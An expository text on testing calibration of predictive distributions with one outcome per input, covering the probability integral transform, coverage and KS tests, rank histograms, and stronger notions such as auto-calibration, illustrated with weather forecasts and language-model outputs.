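# Testing a Model's Predictive Distributions with One Observed Outcome per Input

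## Predictive distributions, observed outcomes and what a calibration test asks

Many models predict probabilities instead of a single value. Weather services publish a chance of rain, central banks publish a range for next year's inflation, and a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. Calibration is the agreement between such probabilities and what then happens. For example, about 80% of the days with a stated 80% chance of rain should turn out wet. A calibration test compares a model's probabilities with recorded outcomes and checks whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Most applications have only one recorded outcome per prediction, which limits what the test can establish.

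### One forecast of tomorrow's temperature

Suppose a model takes this evening's weather observations for a city as input and forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature as a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The bell curve is the predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outcomes for that one input. At noon the next day a thermometer reads 23 °C, which is the realised outcome.

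Statisticians usually write such a forecast as a cumulative distribution function (CDF). For any temperature x, F(x) = P(X ≤ x) is the predicted probability that the temperature will be x or lower. Here F(16) is about 0.16, F(18) is 0.5 and F(22) is about 0.98. The CDF contains the whole forecast, since subtraction gives the probability of any range. For example, the predicted probability of a temperature between 14 and 22 degrees is F(22) − F(14), or about 0.95. The most common calibration test, the probability integral transform (PIT), starts by evaluating F at the observed outcome.

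Defining a correct forecast requires one more distribution. In the setup of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, the forecaster issues a predictive distribution F on each occasion t, and the outcome is one random draw from that occasion's distribution G. A forecaster is ideal if F equals G every time. G is the true conditional distribution, "conditional" because it belongs to a particular input. Nobody observes G, so the tester has only the pairs of forecast and outcome.

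People have long disagreed about how literally to take G. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe two readings. On the first, the input is a coarse description, such as a patient's age and the shape of a tumour, and the true probability is the fraction of people fitting that description who survive five years. This works until the description is so detailed that every patient is unique, which leaves no group to take a fraction of. On the second, nature assigns each individual a distribution and draws the outcome from it once. Every individual then has a well-defined probability, but outcomes alone cannot reveal even whether these probabilities are all 0 or 1. For example, tonight's atmosphere may already determine tomorrow's noon temperature exactly. A tester can use the second reading to state the target without believing that nature is random.

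### Why testers pool many inputs

The forecast above gave 23 °C or warmer a probability of about 0.6%. Even if the model's forecasts were exactly right every day of the year, a warm reading this improbable would still occur about twice a year, and this may have been one of those days. A reading of 18 °C would not have shown that the model was right either, because 18 °C is also plausible under a much vaguer forecast, say one with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. According to Ebert (2007), in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0% or exactly 100%.

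Testers therefore pool forecasts, which can all differ as long as the tester finds some event to which each one assigns the same probability. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses prediction intervals for this. The 95% interval differs from day to day, but over many days 95% of outcomes should fall inside that day's interval. With rain forecasts, the tester only needs to sort the days by stated probability, as Ebert did for 346 day-ahead forecasts for Tampere, Finland, in 2003.

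| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| 10% | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 59 | 5 | 8% |
| 30% | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| 40% | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| 50% | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 60% | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 70% | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| 80% | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| 90% | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 100% | 13 | 11 | 85% |

A single outcome is enough to reject three of these forecasts. It rained on one day with a 0% forecast, and two days with a 100% forecast were dry. The two 100% forecasts can't be rejected this way if the service had rounded 97% up. The other forecasts have to be judged by row, and in every row from 10% upwards it rained less often than forecast.

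Pooling can hide variation in performance when the cases differ, according to a verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. Splitting the pool into more uniform subsets helps, but each subset must then contain enough cases.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

For the 24 days with an 80% forecast, the null hypothesis (the claim under test) is that each day had an 80% chance of rain. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far below the prediction as the 16 wet days observed. Assuming the days are independent, the p-value is about 0.09, so the test does not reject the forecasts at the customary threshold of 0.05.

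This result does not show that the 80% forecasts were calibrated. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong in some stated way. If the true chance of rain on those days was two in three, a test on 24 days has a power of only about 41%, so it would miss the error more often than not. With 240 such days, the power would exceed 99%. The full Tampere record shows the same effect of sample size. Its 346 forecasts together predict about 127 wet days, but only 81 were wet. That gap is about six and a half standard deviations under the null hypothesis, so a test with any sensible threshold would reject it.

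Both calculations assume that the days are independent, which is not true of real weather. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small p-value does not show which assumption is wrong. A large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the model, and the same may be true under many other models.

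This last point matters more in calibration testing than in a drug trial. The null hypothesis of a drug trial is normally that the drug does nothing, so a trial that is too small leaves the drug unproven. In a calibration test, the null hypothesis is that the model is calibrated, which is what the developer hopes, so a test that is too small lets a miscalibrated model pass.

More data do not always help, because a test may be unable to detect a particular kind of error. A forecaster who had given a 23% chance of rain in Tampere every day would have matched the year's total of wet days almost exactly, even though the forecasts did not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

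A calibration test can also reject a model over an error too small to matter. Valentin considers a model whose predicted standard deviation is off by a small fraction ε. The test statistic grows roughly as ε√(2n), where n is the number of outcomes, so any error eventually leads to rejection. At ε = 0.03, that typically happens at around 2,100 outcomes, though a 3% error may not matter to anyone. Valentin proposes deciding beforehand how much miscalibration is acceptable and testing against that margin.

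### Three kinds of distribution from one language model

The temperature model has one output, and it is obvious what to compare it with. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A tester can obtain three different distributions from it, and each has a different observed outcome.

The simplest case is a forecast that the model writes in its reply, such as "70% chance of rain" or a median with a range. The outcome is what actually happens, as with a weather service's forecast. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, can also make such forecasts. If it reports a 90% chance of finishing a job, the outcome is whether it finishes the job.

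At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. The observed outcome is the token that actually comes next in a document somebody else wrote. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) contrasts training, where the model predicts the next token of real text, with use, where it continues from its own earlier output. Once the context contains a passage that the model made up, there is usually no human document that continues from there, and so no observed outcome to test the next prediction against.

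The last is the distribution over whole responses. The probability of one exact string z after a prompt x is a product of next-token probabilities, p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · …, which a tester with access to those probabilities can compute. But people seldom care about the exact string. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a model might answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The paper uses a function B to map every response to a class of answer, and defines the probability of a class as the sum of p(z | x) over all strings z that B puts in it. There are too many strings to list, so the tester estimates these probabilities by sampling responses and counting how many fall in each class. The realised outcome is the class that B assigns to the dataset's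 reference answer.

An agent's choice of action also has a distribution that we can sample. In a hundred runs from the same state, the agent may ask the user a question in 60 and go ahead without asking in the other 40. It is less clear what should count as the realised outcome. If the agent is meant to predict what human operators do, the outcome is the action an operator took in that state. If it is only meant to do the job well, its 60% is not a prediction, and we can't test its calibration until someone specifies the process it should match.

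The three distributions can disagree within a single model. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked several mostly older language models for long lists of numbers that followed a stated distribution. One task used the digits 1 to 9, with 4 to appear 20% of the time and each of the others 10%. Some models, including Qwen-2.5, gave nearly all the probability to a single digit at each step, generally over 0.9 on average. Yet their finished lists came close to the target, with an average gap of about 0.02 per digit across these models. Judged only by its next-token probabilities at one position, such a model would look deterministic.

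A model's stated and sampled distributions also differ. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared language models with human populations on nine tasks, both by sampling many individual answers from the model and by asking it to write down the population's distribution. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they wrote it down. For survey questions, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier findings that next-token probabilities on the answer options are usually much more concentrated than real opinion. A good result for one kind of output is therefore weak evidence about the others, and anyone reporting "calibration" has to specify which kind they tested.

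### Draws from the model and draws from the world

Sampling from a language model is cheap. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, drew 1,000 independent responses to each of their test prompts. With 1,000 draws, a tester who sees an answer 70% of the time knows the model's own probability for it to within about three percentage points either way. (The figure belongs to the model together with its prompt and sampling settings. One setting, the temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and Baldelli and colleagues held it at 1, which leaves them as they are.)

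Repeatedly sampling a model's answers gives information about its predictive distribution but not about the true conditional distribution. Learning about the latter requires draws from the process that the model predicts. For tomorrow's noon temperature, there will be only one thermometer reading to compare with the model's answers, even if we sample a thousand of them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accounts for this in its statistics by keeping repeated readings from the language model on one scenario in one cluster, so they do not count as extra independent evidence.

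Deeper access to a model does not give an auditor a second outcome for the same input. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board might see only patients and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each patient. It might be able to query the program about hypothetical patients, or to read its code. Each further level of access tells the board more about the program, and Dwork and colleagues argue from their results that auditors should at least be able to query the program.

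In some settings, the true distribution is known or can be estimated. Baldelli and colleagues asked models for a random number from a distribution named in the prompt, so the correct distribution was known exactly without any real-world outcomes. *BehaviorBench* has many people's responses to the same task. But ordinary forecasting records, ordinary text and most question-answering datasets are single-draw data, with exactly one observed outcome for each input.

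An auditor with such data might want to make several claims. A modest one is that, over the whole pool, outcomes fall in each part of their predicted ranges as often as they should. A stronger one is that this also holds within particular groups, such as winter days or medical questions, or among all the inputs that receive the same forecast. The strongest is that the predictive distribution is right for almost every individual input. Someone deciding whether to trust tonight's forecast would most like to know this, but single-draw data cannot in general certify it. For example, the Tampere record leaves no real doubt that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, but an auditor cannot use it to identify any day on which the stated probability was wrong, unless that probability was 0% or 100%. Which claims about a model's distributions can single-draw data support?

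## How the probability integral transform test works

The probability integral transform (PIT) test checks the weakest of these claims, the one about the whole pool of inputs. The forecasts usually differ from input to input, so the raw outcomes are not comparable. The PIT puts them on a common scale by replacing each outcome with the probability its forecast assigned to values at or below it. For the forecast centred at 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 23 °C has a PIT value of F(23), or about 0.99. If the next forecast is centred at 10 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C and the thermometer reads 8 °C, the PIT value is about 0.31.

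### Why correct forecasts give uniform PIT values

Suppose F is a continuous CDF and the outcome Y is a random draw from F. Then the PIT value Z = F(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1, which means that P(Z ≤ p) = p for every p in that range. When F is strictly increasing, the proof takes one line:

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p

Here F⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the forecast, the value that the outcome has predicted probability p of being at or below (the median, for p = 0.5). The first equality holds because F is increasing, so the PIT value is at most p exactly when the outcome is at or below the p-quantile. The second equality is the definition of a CDF. If F has flat stretches, the result still holds because outcomes fall there with probability zero.

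Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, also prove the converse for a single fixed F: if Y is continuous and F(Y) is uniform, Y has the distribution F. With many outcomes for one input, the PIT would therefore be a complete test of that input's forecast. With one outcome per input, the tester has to pool PIT values from different forecasts. If every forecast is right, each PIT value is uniform and so is the pool, but a uniform pool can also come from wrong forecasts.

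### From Fisher to forecast evaluation

Ronald Fisher used the transformation in the 1932 edition of his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, and Karl Pearson based a test on it in 1933. Karl's son Egon compared the tests that Fisher, Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman had proposed in *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit* (Pearson, 1938), and warned that intuitions formed on normally distributed data hardly apply to a uniform variable. All of this work concerned ordinary samples, for example, testing whether a set of measurements came from one known distribution.

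Most later papers cite Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952), which extended the idea to several variables. Rosenblatt transformed each variable using its distribution given the variables before it, and showed that the results are uniform and independent.

In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) extended the PIT to forecasting. According to Gneiting and colleagues, Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of how the forecasts were made, and suggested using the PIT to do this. Dawid called the approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In the tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid adds that no observation may contribute to its own forecast, since that would make the method look better than it is.

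Diebold, Gunther and Tay brought the PIT to economics in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, a 1997 working paper published in a journal in 1998, and proved a result that makes it practical. Outcomes such as daily stock returns depend on one another, and the forecast changes every day. But if each forecast is the correct distribution given everything that happened before, the next PIT value is uniform whatever the earlier outcomes were. The PIT values are therefore independent even though the returns are not, so a tester can use any standard test for independent uniform numbers.

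### Reading the histogram

The tester computes one PIT value per input, divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counts the values in each. According to Gneiting and colleagues, 10 or 20 bins are generally enough. With 200 outcomes and 10 bins, if the model is correct, each bin holds 20 values on average and between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. Diebold and colleagues draw such limits on their histograms as dashed lines. The limits apply to one bin at a time, so even with a correct model, the chance that at least one of the ten bins falls outside them is more than one in three.

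Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, illustrate the usual histogram shapes with a simulation. The outcome is Y = X + ε, where the forecaster knows X, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast is a normal distribution correctly centred at X. In samples of 10,000, a predicted standard deviation of 0.75 gave a U-shaped histogram, 1 gave a flat one and 1.25 gave a hump. The table shows the expected counts for 200 outcomes and adds a case where the standard deviation is right but the centre is 0.5 too low.

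| PIT value | Too narrow (0.75) | Too wide (1.25) | Centre too low by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 34 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 17 | 22 | 13 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15 | 25 | 17 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.9–1 | 34 | 11 | 43 |

If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails and fill the end bins, whereas forecasts that are too wide leave too many outcomes near the middle. If the forecasts are centred too low, most outcomes fall above the median, so the counts rise from left to right. Forecasts centred too high produce the opposite slope.

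Gneiting and Ranjan also measure the spread of the PIT values by their variance. A uniform variable has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The forecasts with standard deviation 0.75 give about 0.111, and those with 1.25 give about 0.064. A variance of 1/12 does not prove uniformity, since other distributions have the same variance.

A histogram's shape is a clue to what is wrong with the forecasts, but it can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues write only that U-shaped histograms "often" correspond to forecasts that are too narrow. Suppose every forecast has the correct standard deviation of 1, but half are centred too high by 1 and half too low by 1. About 40 of 200 PIT values would land in each end bin, more than in the too-narrow column above. Widening the forecasts would not correct their centres.

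Some errors produce a mixture of shapes in the histogram. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values of a series resembling financial returns, with changing volatility and more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and forecast the last 4,000. One of their models tracked the volatility but assumed each day's distribution was normal. Its histogram had a hump in the middle and slight peaks at both ends. Forecasts whose tails are too thin usually produce this shape, because a fat-tailed distribution has more outcomes than a normal one both close to the centre and very far from it.

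### Testing for uniformity

A formal test replaces the visual judgement with a p-value. Rosenblatt suggested the chi-square test for transformed data. For each bin, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the results across bins. With ten bins, the total for a correct model exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. With 200 outcomes, the total for the too-narrow forecasts in the table would average about 33, so the test would normally reject them.

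The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every u between 0 and 1, it compares u with the share of PIT values at or below u, and takes the largest gap, D. At the 5% level, the threshold for D is approximately √(ln(40)/(2n)), or 0.096 for n = 200. The test could easily miss the too-narrow forecasts, because the shortage of PIT values in the middle offsets the surplus near 0 before the expected gap exceeds about 0.07. It is much better at detecting a slope, where the gap keeps growing until the middle of the range.

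Diebold and colleagues doubted that a test of this kind has much practical value on its own, because a rejection does not show whether the PIT values are non-uniform, or uniform but dependent on one another. They preferred to look at the histogram and at plots of the correlation between successive PIT values. This is good advice for a developer who wants to improve a model, but an auditor who has to pass or fail a model still needs a rule fixed in advance, and can look at the histogram afterwards.

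### Coverage is the same condition

A central 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% quantile of the forecast to the 95% quantile. An outcome lies inside it exactly when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the interval's coverage, the share of outcomes inside it, equals the share of PIT values in that range. The same holds for an interval between any two quantiles, so if the PIT values are uniform, all these intervals have the right coverage. Conversely, if outcomes fall at or below the p-quantile with frequency p for every p, then P(Z ≤ p) = p, which means the PIT values are uniform. Correct coverage for all such intervals is therefore equivalent to uniform PIT values, and this condition is called probabilistic calibration.

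To test a single interval, the tester counts the outcomes inside and compares the count with a binomial distribution. Take the model with a predicted standard deviation of 0.75 when the truth is 1:

- Its 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.75, or about 1.23, on each side of the centre.
- A normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 falls within 1.23 of its centre about 78% of the time.
- Out of 200 outcomes, about 157 will fall inside, where a calibrated model would average 180.
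- The standard error of the count for a calibrated model is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2.

The count is therefore more than five standard errors short. A coverage test would almost certainly reject this model, though the KS test on the same 200 PIT values might not. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* applies the same reasoning to a forecaster who discovers that 80% of a very large number of outcomes exceeded the stated medians. If the outcomes are independent, this result is almost impossible under the forecaster's own probabilities.

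A tester who tries intervals at several levels, such as 80% and 90%, and reports the worst result has to correct for the extra chances to reject. Valentin puts the probability of at least one false rejection at roughly 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests. The correction is cautious here because the tests share the same outcomes, and an outcome inside the 80% interval is also inside the 90% interval.

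Valentin's alternative tests all the central intervals at once. It "folds" the PIT values around the middle with V = |2Z − 1|, so 0.05 and 0.95 both become 0.9, and 0.5 becomes 0. An outcome lies inside the central interval of level λ exactly when V ≤ λ, so the share of folded values at or below λ is the coverage at that level. A KS test on the folded values therefore checks coverage at every level. For the too-narrow forecasts, folding adds the surpluses at the two ends, which would otherwise cancel. This doubles the largest expected gap to about 0.14, near the 74% level, so the test now usually rejects these forecasts with 200 outcomes.

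Valentin presents the folded KS test as more powerful than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction, but which is more powerful depends on the levels at which the model's coverage is wrong. The KS test uses the same threshold for the gap between observed and nominal coverage at every level, even though observed coverage varies less by chance near 0% and 100%. With 200 outcomes and ten levels, the corrected test at the 90% level rejects when the gap reaches about 6 percentage points, while the KS test requires 9.6. At the 50% level, the two thresholds are nearly equal.

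Folding also discards information, because it treats outcomes far above and far below the median alike. If the height of a PIT histogram rises in a straight line from 0 at the left edge to twice the average at the right, three quarters of the outcomes lie above the predicted median, which is a serious bias. Yet the folded values are exactly uniform, and every central interval has perfect coverage. PIT uniformity requires correct coverage for one-sided intervals too, although Valentin treats it as equivalent to central coverage alone.

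### Discrete outcomes

The theorem fails when the outcome can take only certain values. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to zero, one and two storms next week. F(Y) can then only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so it isn't uniform even if the forecast is exactly right.

The standard remedy is to add a random draw. Gneiting and Ranjan, who credit Brockwell (2007) with the idea, define the randomised PIT as

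Z = F(Y−) + V(F(Y) − F(Y−))

where F(Y−) is the predicted probability of an outcome strictly below Y, and V is now a separate random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If one storm occurs, F(Y−) is 0.5 and F(Y) is 0.8, so Z is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8. Each possible outcome thus has its own stretch of the range, as long as its predicted probability. When the prediction is right, outcomes land in each stretch in proportion to its length, and V spreads them evenly within it, so Z is uniform. If single storms actually occurred 40% of the time, the stretch between 0.5 and 0.8 would be too full by a third. For a continuous forecast, F(Y−) equals F(Y), and the formula reduces to the ordinary PIT.

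Because of the randomisation, two testers with the same data can obtain different PIT values and, in a borderline case, reach different verdicts. A tester can repeat the randomisation several times to see whether the verdict changes. A histogram doesn't need randomisation, since the tester can spread each outcome's count evenly over the interval from which its PIT value would be drawn. Resin and colleagues cite several such variants. They also examine an approach, proposed by Yang in 2024, that leaves F(Y) unrandomised and compares its distribution with the one the forecasts imply. For discrete outcomes, they prove that passing this check doesn't imply that the randomised PIT values are uniform, or vice versa, so a model can pass one check and fail the other.

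### Models that supply only samples

Some models provide only draws from their predictive distribution, not its CDF. Weather services, for example, run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the results as a sample from the forecast distribution. A tester can similarly collect draws from a language model by asking it repeatedly for tomorrow's temperature.

In this case, the outcome's rank replaces the PIT value. The tester sorts the outcome together with the model's n draws, breaking ties at random, and records the outcome's position. If the outcome and the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 positions. With nine draws per input, it should occupy each of the ten positions 10% of the time. Meteorologists plot the positions in a rank histogram, also known as a Talagrand diagram,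 which three groups proposed independently in 1996 and 1997. Its shapes mean the same thing as those of a PIT histogram.

A tester who treats the draws as the whole forecast, and so reads their range as a 100% interval, would reject a perfect model. With nine draws from a perfect model, that range contains the outcome only 80% of the time, because the outcome is the lowest or the highest of the ten values with probability 10% each. Resin and colleagues show more generally that a distribution built from a finite random sample fails probabilistic calibration when the outcome is continuous, even if the sample comes from the true distribution.

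### One-sided tests

The tests so far reject a model for intervals that are too wide as well as too narrow, but the two errors often have different consequences. A robot that underestimates its distance from a cliff edge wastes some time, while one that is overconfident about its position may drive over. Valentin therefore proposes a version that rejects only when coverage is too low. The coverage test then ignores counts that are too high. The folded KS statistic becomes the largest shortfall, which is the maximum of λ minus the observed coverage at λ. Its 5% threshold falls from 0.071 to 0.064 for a year of daily outcomes, because the test no longer rejects when coverage is too high.

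A model can pass the one-sided test by making all its intervals very wide. Valentin recommends widening every forecast until the model passes, and acknowledges that this makes the forecasts less useful. An auditor who uses the test should also report the width of the intervals, and should check the widened forecasts on new outcomes, because the old outcomes determined how much to widen them.

Valentin also describes the one-sided folded test as effectively blind to bias, and considers this desirable when only the spread matters. This holds only for small biases. If the forecasts are off-centre by a quarter of a standard deviation, central coverage falls short by at most 1.5 percentage points. That shortfall reaches the threshold only after about 6,700 outcomes, whereas the ordinary KS test on unfolded PIT values needs about 190. But a bias of one standard deviation lowers the coverage of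 90% intervals to about 74%, and the folded test would normally reject such a model with 100 outcomes.

### Large samples and tolerance

With enough data, all these tests reject almost any real model, because the thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/√n while the model's error stays the same size. If a model's 90% intervals cover 89% of outcomes, for example, the gap is about two standard errors with 3,500 outcomes and more than ten with 100,000.

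Valentin's margin of acceptable miscalibration, or tolerance, is typically between 1 and 5 percentage points. The coverage test with this tolerance rejects only if the count is too low for a true coverage of λ minus the tolerance, or too high for λ plus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, the model with 89% coverage will keep passing however large the sample becomes. Even with a tolerance of 5 points, the test rejects 90% intervals if fewer than about 160 of 200 outcomes fall inside, so the too-narrow model with 157 would still fail. The one-sided KS test can use the tolerance too, rejecting only when the shortfall exceeds the usual threshold plus the tolerance.

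A tolerance solves the problem of large samples but makes the test even more lenient when samples are small. Valentin compares the method to equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic drug works like the original. However, the null hypothesis in an equivalence test is normally that the difference is unacceptably large, and the drug passes only if the data reject it. Valentin's null hypothesis is that the error is within the tolerance, so a model can pass because there are too few data to reject that hypothesis.

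An auditor can also apply the stricter rule to coverage. Showing at the 5% level that 90% intervals cover more than 85% of outcomes requires at least 179 of 200 outcomes to fall inside their intervals. A perfectly calibrated model would pass this test about 65% of the time. With 50 outcomes, at least 47 must fall inside, and the same model would pass only about a quarter of the time.

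## What a flat histogram leaves open

Pooled PIT values can be uniform even when every forecast is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a small simulation and called the result "disconcerting" given how heavily the literature relies on the PIT.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

The simulation is easiest to picture with temperatures. Let Y be tomorrow's temperature in degrees above or below the seasonal average, and let m stand for everything that today's weather reveals about it. Each day, m is a random draw from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is then a draw from N(m, 1). Four forecasters predict Y:

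- The ideal forecaster knows m and predicts N(m, 1).
- The constant forecaster ignores m and predicts N(0, 2) every day.
- The unfocused forecaster knows m, but also tosses a coin for a number t, which is +1 or −1, and predicts an equal mixture of N(m, 1) and N(m + t, 1).
- Hamill's forecaster, adapted from an example by the meteorologist of that name, hands the job to one of three students at random. All three know m, but one predicts N(m + ½, 1), one N(m − ½, 1) and one N(m, 1.69).

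Over 10,000 simulated days, all four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and the forecasters' 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes.

The constant forecaster's histogram is flat because the forecast, N(0, 2), matches the distribution of Y over many days. Y is the sum of m and independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The forecast is still wrong when days are separated by the sign of m. When m is positive, 75% of outcomes exceed the predicted median, and when m is negative, only 25% do. These errors cancel when all days are pooled. An auditor who records m can detect them by testing the two groups of days separately, and the group tests in the next section use this idea.

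The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel in a different way. When t is +1, the forecast is centred half a degree too high, so about 69% of outcomes fall below its median. When t is −1, about 31% do, and the average is 50%. The same happens at every other quantile. Let Φ be the CDF of N(0, 1), and suppose that with t = +1 the p-quantile of the forecast lies x degrees above m. By the definition of a quantile,

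½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = p

When t is −1, the forecast has the same shape but is one degree lower, so its p-quantile is x − 1 degrees above m. The outcome is at or below the p-quantile with probability Φ(x) when t is +1 and Φ(x − 1) when t is −1. Averaging these probabilities over the coin toss gives the left side of the equation, which equals p. This holds for every m, so the unfocused forecaster would also pass separate tests on warm and cold days.

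For Hamill's forecaster, the two biased students together produce a U-shaped histogram, which is approximately cancelled by the hump from the student whose forecasts are too wide. In the pool, the share of PIT values at or below p differs from p by at most 0.0032. The 5% threshold of the KS test falls to that size only at about 180,000 outcomes.

Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a flat rank histogram can come from an unreliable ensemble (a set of simulation runs used as a forecast). Flat histograms can also hide errors when an ensemble predicts several quantities at once. For example, an ensemble may predict temperatures in two towns with the right variance for each but the wrong correlation between them. The histogram for each town can then be flat, while a histogram for the difference between their temperatures is not.

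Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, give an example in which the outcome is a constant c for every input x, and the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model's forecast at x is a normal distribution with mean c + Φ⁻¹(x) and standard deviation 1. The mean is correct at x = 0.5 but about 2 too high at x = 0.975. The PIT value at x is 1 − x, so the PIT values are uniform even though the model wrongly predicts that the outcome rises steeply with x.

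### Stronger notions of calibration

Marginal calibration requires the average forecast to match the overall distribution of outcomes, so the average of F(y) over all inputs must equal P(Y ≤ y) for every value y. The constant forecaster meets this condition, but the unfocused forecaster doesn't. Its random shifts make its average forecast too spread out, with a variance of 2.5 instead of 2. That average assigns 17% probability to temperatures at least 1.5 degrees below the seasonal average, while only 14% of days are that cold. Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between the average predictive CDF and the observed frequencies. In their simulation, this plot revealed the flaws of the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster, but not those of the constant forecaster.

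Auto-calibration requires that, among all inputs that receive the same predictive distribution F, outcomes follow F, that is, P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y). Input-level calibration requires the predictive distribution to equal the true conditional distribution at almost every input.

Input-level calibration implies auto-calibration, because inputs that share a forecast also share a true distribution. Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration, because PIT values that are uniform among the inputs sharing each forecast are also uniform across all inputs. Auto-calibration also implies marginal calibration, as averaging over the forecasts shows. No other implications hold among the four notions, except those that follow from chaining these. The table has a counterexample for each implication that fails.

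| Forecaster | Probabilistic | Marginal | Auto | Input-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfocused | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sign-reversed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Storm forecasts | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The sign-reversed forecaster, also from Gneiting and colleagues, predicts N(−m, 1), so it forecasts warmth when cold is coming. Because m and −m have the same distribution, its average forecast still matches the overall distribution of outcomes. A PIT histogram reveals the problem, since with ten bins the first and last would each hold about 28% of the values.

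Models that are both probabilistically and marginally calibrated but not auto-calibrated are harder to find. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured that such models exist. In *Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2023) credit Tsyplakov (2014) with the first proof and add an example with only three outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are zero, one or two storms next week, and a model issues forecasts A, B and C equally often.

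| Forecast | Predicted chance of 0, 1, 2 storms | Actual frequency of 0, 1, 2 storms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The average forecast gives each outcome a probability of one third, which matches the average frequency. The randomised PIT values are also uniform when the three forecasts are pooled. For example, they are at or below 0.25 in 25% of weeks with forecast A, 10% with B and 40% with C, which average to 25%. Every forecast is still wrong, and an auditor could find the error with a table like Ebert's for the chance of exactly one storm. Exactly one storm occurs in 10% of the weeks when the stated chance is 25%, and in 80% of the weeks when it is 50%.

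The constant forecaster satisfies everything except input-level calibration. For someone who knows nothing about m, N(0, 2) is the correct distribution of tomorrow's temperature. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information, which for the constant forecaster is empty. Auto-calibration means that a forecast is right given the information it contains, however little that is. For example, if m is the sum of two independent parts, each with a variance of ½, a forecaster who knows only the first part, a, can be auto-calibrated by predicting N(a, 1.5).

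Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration as the strongest notion of calibration that respects Dawid's principle of judging a forecaster only on forecasts and outcomes. An auditor who wants to establish more than auto-calibration also has to look at the inputs.

### Two outcomes, three outcomes and continuous outcomes

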